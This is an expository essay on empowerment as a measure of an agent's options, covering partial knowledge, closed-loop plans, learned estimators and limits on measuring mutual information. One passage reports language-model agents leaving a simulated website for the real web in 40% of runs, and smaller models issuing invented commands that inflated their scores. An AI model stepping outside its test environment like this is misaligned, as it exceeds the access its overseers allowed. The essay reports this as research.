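*Keep Your Options Open* had already used the words "objective" and "subjective", but for a different contrast. Its objective score uses the full state of the world, while its subjective score uses only what the agent has sensed so far. An agent using the subjective score lacks information but has no false beliefs. If it correctly allows for what it doesn't know, it will on average score its options too low, whereas false beliefs can raise or lower the score, as the switch example shows.

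### Two levers and unknown wiring

An agent can pull either of two levers to turn a light red or green. Under one wiring, the left lever makes the light red and the right lever makes it green. The other wiring reverses this. The agent doesn't know which wiring it has and considers both equally likely.

| | Chance of red after pulling left | Chance of red after pulling right | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
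| First wiring | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Second wiring | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Average of the two | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The agent fully controls the light under either wiring. But when it doesn't know which wiring is real and averages over both, the two levers give the same probabilities for the light's state, so its score is zero.

Partial knowledge gives a score in between. If the agent is 75% sure of the wiring, the capacity of its averaged table is 0.19 bits. At 90% it is 0.53 bits, and at 99% it is 0.92 bits.

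The switch with the loose contact, which does the wrong thing one time in ten, also has a capacity of 0.53 bits. Over a single step, the two situations have identical tables. But the agent could learn everything about the wiring from one test pull, while it would learn nothing about the loose switch's next attempt from testing it. A table that averages over both kinds of uncertainty therefore doesn't show whether the agent could reduce that uncertainty.

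To account for a test, the agent has to look two steps ahead and let its second action depend on the first result. Suppose it pulls the left lever and the light turns red. It now knows the wiring, so it can pull left again for red or right for green. It can always produce the final colour it wants, so its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

If the agent fixes both pulls in advance, the score remains zero even with two steps, because the final colour depends only on the second lever, whose effect is still unknown. If the score counts both colours instead of only the last, the agent scores 1 bit even with fixed plans. Whichever wiring is in place, pulling the same lever twice leaves the colour as it was after the first pull, and pulling different levers changes it. The agent therefore controls whether the colour changes, but it still can't choose to end on red.

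### Why ignorance lowers the average score

The levers are an extreme case of a general rule. Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the tables of probabilities that might be correct, let p(k) be the agent's probability for the k-th table, and let C be the capacity. Then

C(Σ p(k) Wₖ) ≤ Σ p(k) C(Wₖ).

The left side is the score of an agent that averages the tables and then calculates. The right side is the average score of an agent that finds out which table is correct and then calculates. In mathematical terms, capacity is convex in the channel.

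The proof has two steps. In the first, the pattern of actions stays fixed and an observer learns which wiring is in place. This extra information can't reduce what the observer learns about the levers from the light, so on average the mutual information can't fall. In the second, the agent can choose a different pattern of actions for each wiring. This can't lower the score either, because the agent could always keep the old pattern.

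Salge and colleagues give the same result in three stages, and credit the proof to Capdepuy:

score with no knowledge of the state ≤ score with partial knowledge ≤ score with full knowledge.

They call this partial knowledge a context. For example, an agent might know that it is north of some landmark without knowing its own exact position.

Ignorance doesn't always lower an agent's score. In the lock-pick example, a person without a pick has 3 bits on most days and 0 bits when locked out. The average, 3 × (1 − q), is also the capacity of a single table that doesn't specify which kind of day it will be. A locked door blocks all eight plans equally, so knowing about it in advance wouldn't change which plan leads where. Knowing the wiring does matter, because the wiring determines which lever does what.

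Finding out does not always raise the score, either. Suppose an agent thinks a light switch is equally likely to work or to have a cut wire, in which case the lamp stays dark. Its averaged table has a capacity of 0.32 bits. After a test, the score is either 1 bit or 0, which averages 0.5. The test is worth making, but half the time the agent learns that it has fewer options than it hoped. The rule also need not hold for an agent whose probabilities are wrong. If the wire is cut but the agent is certain that the switch works, its score starts at 1 bit and can only fall when it checks.

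Short of the full state of the world, the best context an agent could have is its whole history of actions and sensor readings. But the number of possible histories grows quickly. With five actions and ten possible readings, there are 50 combinations at each step and about 10¹⁷ histories of ten steps. Klyubin and colleagues therefore proposed in 2008 that the agent compress its history with a small machine that has a limited number of internal states. The machine updates its state at each step from the latest action and reading. The agent looks for a machine whose state raises its empowerment as far as possible above the score without context. It can estimate both scores from its own records, without being told the true state of the world.

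### A maze with a cue

Wilson and colleagues used a small maze to connect exploration with empowerment. Their agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side holds cheese and the other gives a shock, with either arrangement equally likely. The cue shows an arrow pointing to the cheese. Once the agent goes left or right, it is trapped and sees the same thing forever. Its preferences are for cheese and against shocks, and it plans only one step ahead.

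| The agent's situation | Actions it can tell apart by their results | Subjective potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit |
| Trapped on the left or right | 1 | 0 bits |
| After seeing the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

At the start, going left and going right each give an even chance of cheese or a shock, so they count as one action. After the agent has seen the arrow, one side leads to cheese, the other leads to a shock, and staying at the cue shows the arrow again.

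The agent in this experiment follows active inference, a theory from neuroscience. Such agents choose actions they expect to lead to preferred observations and to reduce their uncertainty. The agent visits the cue because the arrow is informative, even though it can't plan the second step that would take it to the cheese. Wilson and colleagues conclude that such an agent doesn't need empowerment as a separate goal, since its exploration already increases its empowerment.

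The rule about averages explains the increase. An agent that knew from the start where the cheese was would have three distinguishable actions and 1.585 bits before it moved. Visiting the cue lets the agent distinguish two actions that it couldn't tell apart before, without changing what the maze allows. A closed-loop score with a horizon of two steps would also give the starting position 1.585 bits, because from there the agent can look at the arrow and then choose.

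The experiment is limited evidence that exploration increases empowerment in general. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand and made them correct, so the agent never had to learn the rules of the maze. The result also depends on what the agent observes. In the standard software version of the maze, each observation includes the agent's position, so going left and going right look different from the start. Empowerment is therefore at its maximum before the agent moves, and visiting the cue can't increase it. Wilson and colleagues built the smaller version for this reason, and they suggest calculating empowerment only over observations that the agent has preferences about.

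The maze also shows why they set actual empowerment aside. An agent that loves cheese will always visit the cue and then go to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout.

### Options that nobody could find

An agent can know the rules of its world perfectly and still be unable to use some of its options. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell points out that anyone with an internet connection could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing certain fairly short sequences of characters. If the score counts every possible sequence, that money counts as just as accessible to them as the money in their own bank accounts, even though in practice nobody could work out what to type.

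A safe with a four-digit combination is a simpler case. Its owner can open it or leave it closed, and so has 1 bit of control over the door. A stranger could enter the same digits, so the two have equal objective empowerment. But if the stranger has one try and considers all 10,000 combinations equally likely, every combination has the same row in the stranger's table, a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the door, and the capacity falls to about 0.00005 bits. Averaging over ignorance gives a sensible answer here because the stranger has no chance to search, whereas it gave a misleading zero for the levers, which the agent could have tested.

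This works when the agent lacks information. In Cannell's example, though, the agent may have all the information it needs and lack only the computing power to use it. The secret key to a digital wallet can follow mathematically from public data, but calculating it would take far too long. A real agent therefore shouldn't count the wallet among its options, even though an ideal reasoner would. Cannell suggests counting only states that the agent is likely to be able to reach, according to a realistic model of it as a physical system with limited computing power. No program can calculate the true capacity over a long horizon, and Cannell expects the practical approximations used instead to reduce the problem.

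*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, takes a similar approach to measuring a person's ability to attain their goals. It uses a model of how the person behaves instead of assuming that they act optimally, so someone who would not find the key gets no credit for the wallet. But the measure is only as good as that model, and it needs a list of goals, which empowerment was meant to do without.

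### Plans that allow for a second look

As the lever example showed, an agent that fixes its plan in advance can't benefit from what it learns on the way. According to the same paper, a closed-loop score is never lower than an open-loop one, because a closed-loop agent can always ignore what it sees and carry out a fixed sequence. Salge and colleagues suspected that the two scores would differ little in most situations, and that the closed-loop score would be much harder to calculate.

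They were right about the amount of computation required. With two levers and two colours, there are four fixed sequences of two pulls, but eight plans in which the second pull may depend on the first colour. With five actions, two possible readings and five steps, there are 3,125 fixed sequences and about 5 × 10²¹ plans that respond to the readings. Capdepuy showed that directed information, a measure that accounts for the order in which actions and observations occur, can simplify the calculation.

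*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a "dangerous" grid world in which open-loop and closed-loop empowerment differ greatly. An agent that acts without looking is likely to be sent back to the start. If each blind step carried a 50% risk, for example, only about one ten-step plan in a thousand would succeed. Open-loop empowerment at the centre of the grid therefore falls quickly as plans get longer, and the highest score is inside a corridor. Closed-loop empowerment at the centre grows with the square of the plan's length, so the same agent in the same grid would prefer to stay at the centre if it used this score.

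Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used an open-loop score when they compared empowerment with the maximum occupancy principle. Their agent also had to act on incomplete information. It knew its position and energy, but it could see whether either of the two food sources was full only while standing on that source. At each step, a full source stayed full with probability 0.8, and an empty one refilled with probability 0.2.

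The agent's belief about each source is the probability that the source is full, and the agent updates it with every observation. When the agent leaves a full source, its belief about that source falls from 1 to 0.8 after one step, 0.68 after two, and about 0.51 after eight, when it reaches the other source. By then it knows almost nothing about whether the source it left is still full.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made these beliefs part of the agent's state. An occupancy agent then stores a value for each combination of position, energy and beliefs, and it calculates that value from the beliefs it might hold after its next observation. They rounded beliefs to steps of 0.1, which gives 121 pairs of beliefs. With 25 positions and 31 energy levels, that makes about 94,000 states.

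They also tested an active inference agent whose only preference was to avoid running out of energy. Like the occupancy agent, it looked about 100 steps ahead and updated its beliefs in the same way. A setting controlled how random its choices were. With very little randomness, it survived for about 4,900 steps on average and spent 99.8% of its time on a single food source. With much more randomness, it used both sources but survived for only about 540 steps. At the setting where its lifespan came closest to the occupancy agent's, it made 3.8 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent.

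Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say the empowerment agent stayed near one source because of its five-step horizon, but its score was also open-loop. The agent predicted how its beliefs would drift over the five steps without letting any action depend on what it observed in between. They justify leaving out feedback by saying that empowerment considers all possible futures, but a closed-loop score considers them too.

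Fixed plans probably explain little of this result. Feedback would be most useful to an agent that found one source empty and went to the other, but that journey takes eight steps and the plans cover only five. Within five steps, feedback would mainly help an agent that was already close to food. Such an agent could wait at an empty source until the food came back, and then leave. That would raise the scores near the source and give the agent another reason to stay.

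The short horizon may not be the full explanation either. The active inference agent looked 20 times as far ahead and allowed for future observations, and it still settled at one source when its choices were nearly deterministic. The empowerment agent was fully deterministic, while the occupancy principle favours varied actions. The experiment changed the horizon, the use of feedback, the amount of randomness and the objective together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

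Isolating the effect of feedback would require comparing open-loop and closed-loop empowerment over at least nine steps, enough for the agent to check one source and walk to the other. Open-loop empowerment alone would involve about 2 million fixed action sequences for each of the 94,000 states, and letting actions depend on what the agent has seen would add more possibilities.

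## Can the score be learned from experience?

The agents in the examples so far started with a table of probabilities, though the table was sometimes wrong. An agent that starts without one has only a record of what it did and what followed. It can learn a world model from this record and use the model to calculate the score, or try to estimate the score without predicting the world in full.

### Learning the dynamics first

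Jung and colleagues tested a learned model on their pendulum, but not on the bicycle or the acrobot. The agent started without the equations of motion. For each of its five motor settings, it learned one predictor for the change in the pole's angle over the next step and another for the change in its speed, making ten in all. Each predictor was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits smooth curves to data and gives a margin of error for every prediction. The margin widens with distance from past observations. The agent looked three steps ahead by feeding each prediction into the next.

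The margins of error affect the score. In a region the agent has never visited, its predictions for all five settings are vague and overlap, so the calculated empowerment is low, as it was for the agent that didn't know how its levers were wired. Jung and colleagues corrected for this with a rule that favours the unknown:

adjusted score = c + u × (log₂ N − c).

Here c is the calculated empowerment score of a state and N is the number of action sequences. The weight u measures the agent's uncertainty about the step that leads to the state, from 0 for the most certain predictions to 1 for the least certain. With 125 sequences, a state with a calculated score of 2 bits gets an adjusted score of about 4.5 bits if u is one half, and the maximum of 6.97 bits if u is 1. As the agent collects data, u falls and the adjusted score approaches the calculated one.

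The pole began each 500-step run hanging down, and the agent refitted its model every 10 steps. The pole first reached the upright position after about 250 steps, and the agent's performance levelled off after three runs. Jung and colleagues compared the agent with RMAX, a standard method that visits unfamiliar states first and learns both a model of the world and the penalties of an explicit task. RMAX needed 23 runs with the coarsest of four grids and 165 with the finest. Once trained, RMAX was better at the task, with a score of about 78 against the agent's 56.

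Empowerment does not explain all of the difference in speed. RMAX divided the states into cells and had to learn about each cell separately, while the Gaussian processes could generalise from a few observations to nearby states. RMAX also had to find out where the goal was, whereas an empowerment agent heads for the upright position anyway. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can learn a good enough model of a simple system in about 1,500 steps. This agent had exact readings of the angle and speed, a list of five actions, and a world that changes smoothly. A door latch is harder to learn, because moving the door one more millimetre can greatly change what happens next.

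### Guessing the action from its result

Learning to predict is also difficult for an agent that sees the world through a camera, since most of the picture may have nothing to do with its actions. The agent can instead look at a result and guess which action it took, using a program called a decoder or discriminator. If it usually guesses correctly, its actions must have distinguishable effects.

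The method relies on the symmetry of mutual information, which one can also write as

I(A;S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′) = E[ log p(a|s′) − log p(a) ],

where E is the average over actions and their results. The agent knows p(a), because it chooses how often to use each action. It doesn't know p(a|s′), the correct probability of each action given the result, so it uses the decoder's guess q(a|s′) instead:

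estimate = E[ log q(a|s′) − log p(a) ].

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the size of the error:

I − estimate = E[ log p(a|s′) − log q(a|s′) ].

The right side is the error D in the formula for variational empowerment. D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the decoder's guesses. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and it is too low by exactly D.

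The switch with the loose contact, which works nine times in ten, shows how the bound behaves. With both positions used equally often, the true mutual information is 0.53 bits.

| Probability the decoder gives to the position that matches the lamp | Estimate (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 99% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 10% | −2.00 | 2.54 |

The estimate is less accurate if the decoder is overconfident or underconfident, and it falls below zero if the decoder has the links between actions and results backwards. Training the decoder to guess better raises the estimate towards the true value. This requires only examples of actions and their results, not a table of probabilities. The estimate cannot exceed the true value on average over fresh examples, but it can be too high on the training examples if the decoder has memorised them.

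### From single actions to skills

In 2015, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende used this kind of bound to estimate empowerment, which took it beyond small worlds with short lists of states. Researchers then applied it to skills. A skill is a learned course of behaviour that lasts several steps, such as walking to the north wall. The agent picks a skill z at random and follows it for a while, and the decoder tries to identify the skill from what happened. The agent's intrinsic reward is

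r = log q(z|o) − log p(z),

where o is whatever the decoder gets to see. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, explain how two well-known methods differ in this respect. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, the decoder sees where the skill started and ended, so the agent learns to reach different destinations. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2019), usually shortened to DIAYN, it sees individual states along the way, so the agent learns to take different paths.

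Suppose an agent has eight skills and uses them equally often. The reward is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, if the decoder always identifies the skill, and 0 if it guesses at random. Strouse and colleagues convert the average reward into an effective number of skills by raising 2 to that power.

Skills make long horizons manageable. With five actions available at each step, there are 9.8 million possible ten-step sequences, while eight skills need only eight labels however long they last. But the estimate then depends on what the agent has learned to do and on how many skills the designer allows. An agent with eight skills can never score more than 3 bits, even where it could bring about a hundred different outcomes.

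The agent and its decoder learn together. The decoder's predictions determine the agent's reward, and the agent's behaviour supplies the decoder's training examples. This makes the estimate hard to trust early on, when neither has learned much.

### Too high or too low

A score learned from a small record can be too high or too low, depending on the method. Suppose a machine has 100 buttons and displays a random ten-digit number whichever button the agent presses. The agent tries each button once and gets 100 different numbers. If it fills in its table by counting, every button appears to lead reliably to its own number. The calculated score is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, although the agent has no control over the number.

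Pressing each button ten times doesn't help. The agent gets 1,000 different numbers, so in its counts each number still identifies the button that produced it. The score stays at 6.64 bits until the same numbers start to appear under different buttons.

Counting works better when results recur often, but taking the maximum over patterns of use makes the remaining error worse. Suppose each of the 100 buttons lights a red or green lamp at random, so the true score is zero, and the agent presses each button ten times. With equal use of the buttons, the estimate averages about 0.08 bits. But one button will almost certainly have given red at least eight times, and another green at least eight times. Using only those two yields at least 0.28 bits, so the maximisation selects the buttons that look most different by chance.

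A decoder can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate the agent's control. Suppose the agent enters a new room where each of its eight skills would lead to a different outcome, so it has 3 bits of control there. The decoder has no examples from this room, and if it gives every skill a probability of one in eight, the estimate is log₂ (1/8) + log₂ 8 = 0 bits.

This second error can prevent its own correction. Say the agent's skills lead to only four distinguishable places in the old room, two skills to each, for a reward of 2 bits. When the agent enters the new room, its reward drops to 0, so training steers it back to the old one. The decoder then never gets the examples that would have raised the reward to 3 bits. Strouse and colleagues call this pessimistic exploration. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022), which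 teaches skills from recorded movements, describes a similar "dead loop" at the start of training. The skills all look alike at first, so the decoder can't distinguish them, and the agent gets no reward that would make them differ.

### A bonus for disagreement

A low reward can have two causes. If all eight skills lead to the same place, the agent has to change its skills. If the decoder merely lacks examples, the agent should keep visiting states to collect more. A single decoder that gives all the skills equal probability doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

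Strouse and colleagues therefore train several decoders from different random starting points and reward the agent when they disagree. They call the bonus DISDAIN, short for discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward:

bonus = H(average of the guesses) − average of H(each guess).

With two decoders and two skills, it works out as follows:

| First decoder | Second decoder | Average guess | Bonus |
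|---|---|---|---|
| certain of skill 1 | certain of skill 2 | 50/50 | 1 bit |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 bits |
| certain of skill 1 | certain of skill 1 | certain of skill 1 | 0 bits |

The average prediction is the same in the top two rows. But in the top row the decoders disagree, so at least one must be wrong in a way that more examples would correct, while in the middle row they all give the skills similar probabilities. As examples accumulate, the decoders converge and the bonus disappears. The method relies on untrained decoders being wrong in different ways. If they all gave every skill equal probability in the new room, there would be no disagreement and so no bonus.

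Strouse and colleagues tried the bonus in a grid of four rooms and in 57 Atari video games. Agents with the bonus learned more skills than agents without it, and more than agents given general-purpose bonuses for visiting new states.

*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out that the bonus runs out. If one skill reaches the new room first and keeps going there, the decoders soon agree about the room, and the other skills get no bonus for going there. They may even do worse than before, because the decoders now associate the room with the first skill and will misidentify any other skill that arrives.

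### How much can a sample prove?

More data would reduce both errors, but there is a limit to what data can guarantee. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers every method that takes N independent samples and returns a figure that, whatever the distribution, does not exceed the true mutual information, with 99% confidence. It proves that with 50 or more samples, the figure will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, with a probability of at least 96%. For a method that knows exactly how the two variables occur together but has only samples of each one separately, the limit is ln N.

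The factor of 2 comes from the birthday problem. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. In general, repeats stay rare until the number of samples approaches the square root of the number of possible results. An agent that has seen N different results without a repeat may therefore be in a world with unlimited possible results or one with only about N², and its record would look much the same in both. A method that must be right in both worlds can't establish an entropy above about ln N², which is 2 ln N. Mutual information is never larger than the entropy of the results, so the same limit applies to it.

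| Samples | 2 ln N + 5, in bits | ln N, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| 1 million | 47.1 | 19.9 |
| 1 billion | 67.0 | 29.9 |

A thousand times as much data raises the general limit by only 20 bits. In other words, the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information to be certified (*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, 2019). McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in a published proof that a popular neural estimator needs far fewer samples.

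So no agent can prove from experience alone that it has hundreds of bits of control. This limit matters for long horizons and detailed sensors, but it hardly applies to most of the scores in small worlds, which are below 10 bits. The theorem also doesn't prevent an agent from using assumptions. If an agent knows that its lamp has only two conditions, or that its pendulum moves smoothly, it can rule out many of the worlds that a fully general method must allow for.

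The theorem also doesn't rule out estimates without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose one that estimates two entropies and subtracts them. It may come out too high or too low, but in their tests it could give realistic figures for large amounts of information. An agent that only has to choose between two rooms can do without a guarantee, but it needs errors of similar size in both rooms, which a decoder trained in only one of them does not provide.

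### Modelling only what the agent controls

Better decoders take a lot of training. To improve its skills, an agent has to compare them with slightly altered versions, and a decoder trained on the old skills is out of date for the new ones. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, argue that this made the bounds in earlier methods too loose, so those methods learned few skills. Their own previous method, Skillset Empowerment, fitted the decoder to each altered version. It needed a simulator because there could be thousands of these versions, too many to try out in the world.

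A simulator can be hard to learn. In one of their test worlds, a small agent moves across a grid of coloured squares, and every square changes colour at random after each action. A full world model would have to predict these colours, which is impossible and would not help the agent work out its options.

Latent-Predictive Empowerment replaces the future picture with a short code C. One network predicts the code from the starting state and a sequence of actions, while another computes a code from the state that actually followed. The skills are rated by

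score = I(Z;C) − average D(code from the actions ‖ code from the result),

where Z is the choice of skill and D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first term is high if the skills use different actions that lead to different predicted codes. The second removes credit for actions that lead to the same result.

Suppose, for example, that two skills take different routes to the same square. The first network could give them separate codes, which would add 1 bit to the score. But the second network receives only the final square, which is the same for both routes, so the best it can do is give each code a probability of one half. This mismatch subtracts 1 bit, leaving a score of 0. If the routes ended on different squares, both networks could assign the same two codes, and the score would be 1 bit.

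Only the second term needs real results, and the agent can take most of these from its stored experience. It can compare thousands of altered skills by predicting codes. Levy and colleagues tested the method in five small worlds. In the four-room worlds, each action also sends the agent to a random room, so it can control its position within a room but not which room it is in. In the "carrying" versions, the agent can also move an object. The figures below are converted from nats to bits.

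| World | Latent-Predictive Empowerment | Skillset Empowerment with a simulator | Skillset Empowerment with codes learned by a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 9.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Four rooms, carrying | 12.4 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| Changing colours | 6.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Changing colours, carrying | 9.4 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Car in a valley | 8.8 | 8.8 | 6.3 |

A score of 12.4 bits corresponds to about 5,400 distinct skills. The new method did about as well as the one that had a simulator, while the version with codes from a standard method did much worse in the random worlds. That version was not rewarded for giving different results different codes. Another version, which learned a full simulator, matched the others only in the valley, the only one of the five worlds without randomness.

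The method still needs a learned model, though a simpler one, and stored examples of what its action sequences led to. Its skills are open-loop, so the agent can't correct itself partway through. Levy and colleagues say this may restrict the method to short horizons, particularly in very random worlds. They proved that the same set of skills maximizes both their score and the mutual information between skills and final states, but only under conditions that are more realistic for small sets of skills. Because the method takes a lot of computation, they tested it in worlds with image observations but simple underlying states.

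### Recognising the real future

Another group of methods learns to recognise futures without predicting them. A network receives the agent's current state and action along with several possible future states. One of these really followed, and the rest come from other moments in the record. The network learns to give the real one the highest rating. With enough training, its rating for a future s⁺ approaches

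log [ p(s⁺|s,a) / p(s⁺) ],

apart from a constant. A second rating, learned without the action, approaches log [ p(s⁺|s) / p(s⁺) ]. Subtracting it leaves

log [ p(s⁺|s,a) / p(s⁺|s) ],

which compares how likely the future was after this action with how likely it was in general. If a lamp is on half the time, and always after someone sets the switch to up, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 1 bit. The average over actions and futures is their mutual information. This is called contrastive learning, because the network learns from the contrast between real and false futures.

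In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) used it to train assistants that increase another agent's influence instead of their own. The assistant's reward is the estimated effect of a person's current action on the state a random number of steps later. They call the discounted sum of these rewards "effective empowerment". It measures the influence people have when they behave as they usually do, not the maximum they could have.

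They tested it in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a program trained to imitate human players in the role of the person. The numbers are the rewards the pair earned:

| Kitchen | Contrastive estimate | Assistant that infers the person's goal | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
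| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The earlier method estimates a person's options from how much the final states of random behaviour vary. In all three kitchens, it did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In a simpler game with movable obstacles, it learned faster than the contrastive method with two obstacles but fell behind with five or more.

The contrastive method needs no world model or list of goals, but it must observe the person's actions, and it assumes that the person and the assistant see the same state. The assistant learns by trial and error alongside the person, and Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people. Their results show that the estimate is useful for assistance, but not how accurate it is.

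Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, did check the accuracy. Their agents are language models that read a description of their situation and reply with an action. Counting works badly here because it would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states, although they describe the same one. Their estimator, EELMA, first uses a pretrained language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then applies the contrastive method.

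EELMA's estimates agreed well with directly calculated values on which states scored higher, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. The tests used a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between rods. When the wording of the descriptions varied, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for direct counting. The direct counting errors are large, since agents in games of this kind averaged about 0.2 to 0.4 bits.

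EELMA also measures effective empowerment, so the score depends on the agent as well as the world. In one grid, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when the researchers removed the instruction to reason in writing before acting. The available moves were the same, but the agent made less use of them.

In more realistic tests, a high score sometimes came from control that nobody wanted. One model left a simulated website for the real one in 40% of its runs, and the variety of pages it reached raised its score. In a set of customer-service tasks that all the models nearly always failed, smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. EELMA counted these messages as results of the models' actions, and the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones. These scores were poor guides to ability, though they may still have been accurate measures of influence,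 since the commands did determine which message came back.

Some estimates were certainly wrong, because the true quantity can't be negative but the average score was −0.09 bits when an agent typed an invalid username or password. Song and colleagues attribute this to the contrastive approximation, in which the unwanted constants don't always cancel. The method works without a simulator or goals, but it needs a large record of the agent's behaviour and a language model that already recognises when two descriptions mean the same thing.

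### Scoring actions at the moment of choice

If the agent has to learn from any of these estimates as a bonus added to the reward, the bonus changes its choices only after its value function has been updated to reflect it. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, avoids this delay with a technique familiar from language models. A policy trained for a task proposes N possible actions, and a separate score helps to pick one. A designer can then change the weight of empowerment without retraining the agent.

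The score comes from two learned models. One gives the probability pₑ of the next state for a particular action, and the other gives its probability pₘ when the action is unknown. For the next state that the first model expects, the action's score is

J = ln(pₑ/pₘ) + pₘ/pₑ − 1.

The last two terms average to zero in theory, but they prevent single estimates from being negative. The score is 0 if the expected state is equally likely under both models, 1.2 nats if the action makes it eight times as likely, and 4.9 nats if the action makes it only one eighth as likely. An action with a vague prediction can therefore score higher than one with a precise effect. Kobayashi notes that errors in the models may draw the agent towards places where its actions increase uncertainty, which can help it learn.

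Giving empowerment more weight made performance worse in a simulated task where a pole starts upright and only has to stay there, but better in a task where the agent has to find a distant target. Kobayashi then varied the weight at random between training runs and tested the result on three simulated walking robots. The mixture did best for one robot, but always choosing the highest-scoring action did better for another, and the ordinary policy did better for the third. Each robot had only eight repetitions, and none of these experiments compared the score with the true empowerment.

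The method assumes that the agent can read the full state and has a task to learn from, and it looks only one step ahead. It also takes the expected next state from the model itself, so it estimates subjective empowerment.

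## How can options be valued when the outcomes cannot be listed?

All the scores so far need a list of possible outcomes. Empowerment starts from a table with a column for each sensor reading, and even the agent that didn't know how its levers were wired could average over two known possibilities. Sometimes the list is incomplete. If a delivery robot's floor plan shows no latches, its world model doesn't represent them, so the robot can't assign them even a low probability.

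Economists use the term "unforeseen contingencies" for events that a person has not considered. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) distinguishes these from events that a person has considered and given a probability of zero. Suppose someone tells a robot that "the cupboard door might latch, or it might not". A robot that has already given latching a probability, even zero, learns nothing from this, but one that has never considered latches may change its plans. A person could often have thought of an unforeseen contingency with more time.

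### A gap in the table

Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who can spend money on an umbrella, save it or invest it in Haiti. The results depend on the weather and on whether Haiti has a revolution:

| Use of the money | Wet, with a revolution | Wet, without one | Dry, with a revolution | Dry, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Savings | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
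| Investment in Haiti | −100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |

A person who has thought only about the weather has a table with two columns, wet and dry, and it isn't clear what to enter for the investment. Entering 10 assumes there will be no revolution, which in some settings amounts to giving revolution a probability of zero.

The economist Paolo Ghirardato proposed entering the whole set of possible results, −100 and 10, and giving weight α to the worst and 1 − α to the best. Investing is then worth 10 − 110α. If the probability of rain is one half, the umbrella is worth 5.5, so the person invests only if α is below about 0.04. The person can therefore be cautious without assigning a probability to revolution. However, they have to know that −100 is possible, and Dekel and colleagues object that the theory takes the set of possible results as given.

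Peter Fishburn suggested making the list complete by treating every conceivable combination of results as a separate state. For example, "the umbrella gives 5, saving gives 0 and investing gives −100" is one state. A robot could similarly list every picture its camera might show. But such a list doesn't indicate which entries deserve attention. To apply standard decision theory to it, a person would also have to rank a vast number of artificial acts that nobody could offer them.

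### Menus of meals

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, took a different route and started from choices. Suppose a diner has to choose a menu now for a dinner several months away, and will choose a meal from that menu on the night. Kreps's theory concerns how the diner ranks the menus. Apart from requiring a consistent ranking, it has two main axioms:

1. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu made from its items.
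2. If adding an item to a menu makes no difference, adding it to a longer version of that menu makes no difference either.

Kreps proved that a diner whose ranking satisfies these axioms chooses as if each menu x had the value

V(x) = Σₛ max over b in x of U(b,s).

Here s is a taste the diner might have on the night, and U(b,s) is how good meal b would be for someone with that taste. For each possible taste, the formula takes the best meal on the menu, then adds up the results. Suppose there are two tastes:

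| | Steak | Fish | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First taste | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Second taste | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A menu with only steak is worth 6 + 1 = 7. Adding fish raises this to 6 + 3 = 9, while adding salad instead raises it to 6 + 5 = 11. Once the menu has both steak and salad, fish adds nothing, because either steak or salad is better than fish under each taste.

The calculation resembles the one for door B, but that example began with a list of possible situations, whereas Kreps begins with the ranking and derives the tastes from it. Suppose we know only that a diner prefers a menu of steak and salad to either meal alone. A diner with a single known taste would value the menu only as much as its better meal, so having both would be no improvement. This diner must therefore allow for at least two tastes, one that favours steak and one that favours salad. We can infer this without listing what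 might change the diner's mind, such as hot weather or illness.

### Paying to keep a choice open

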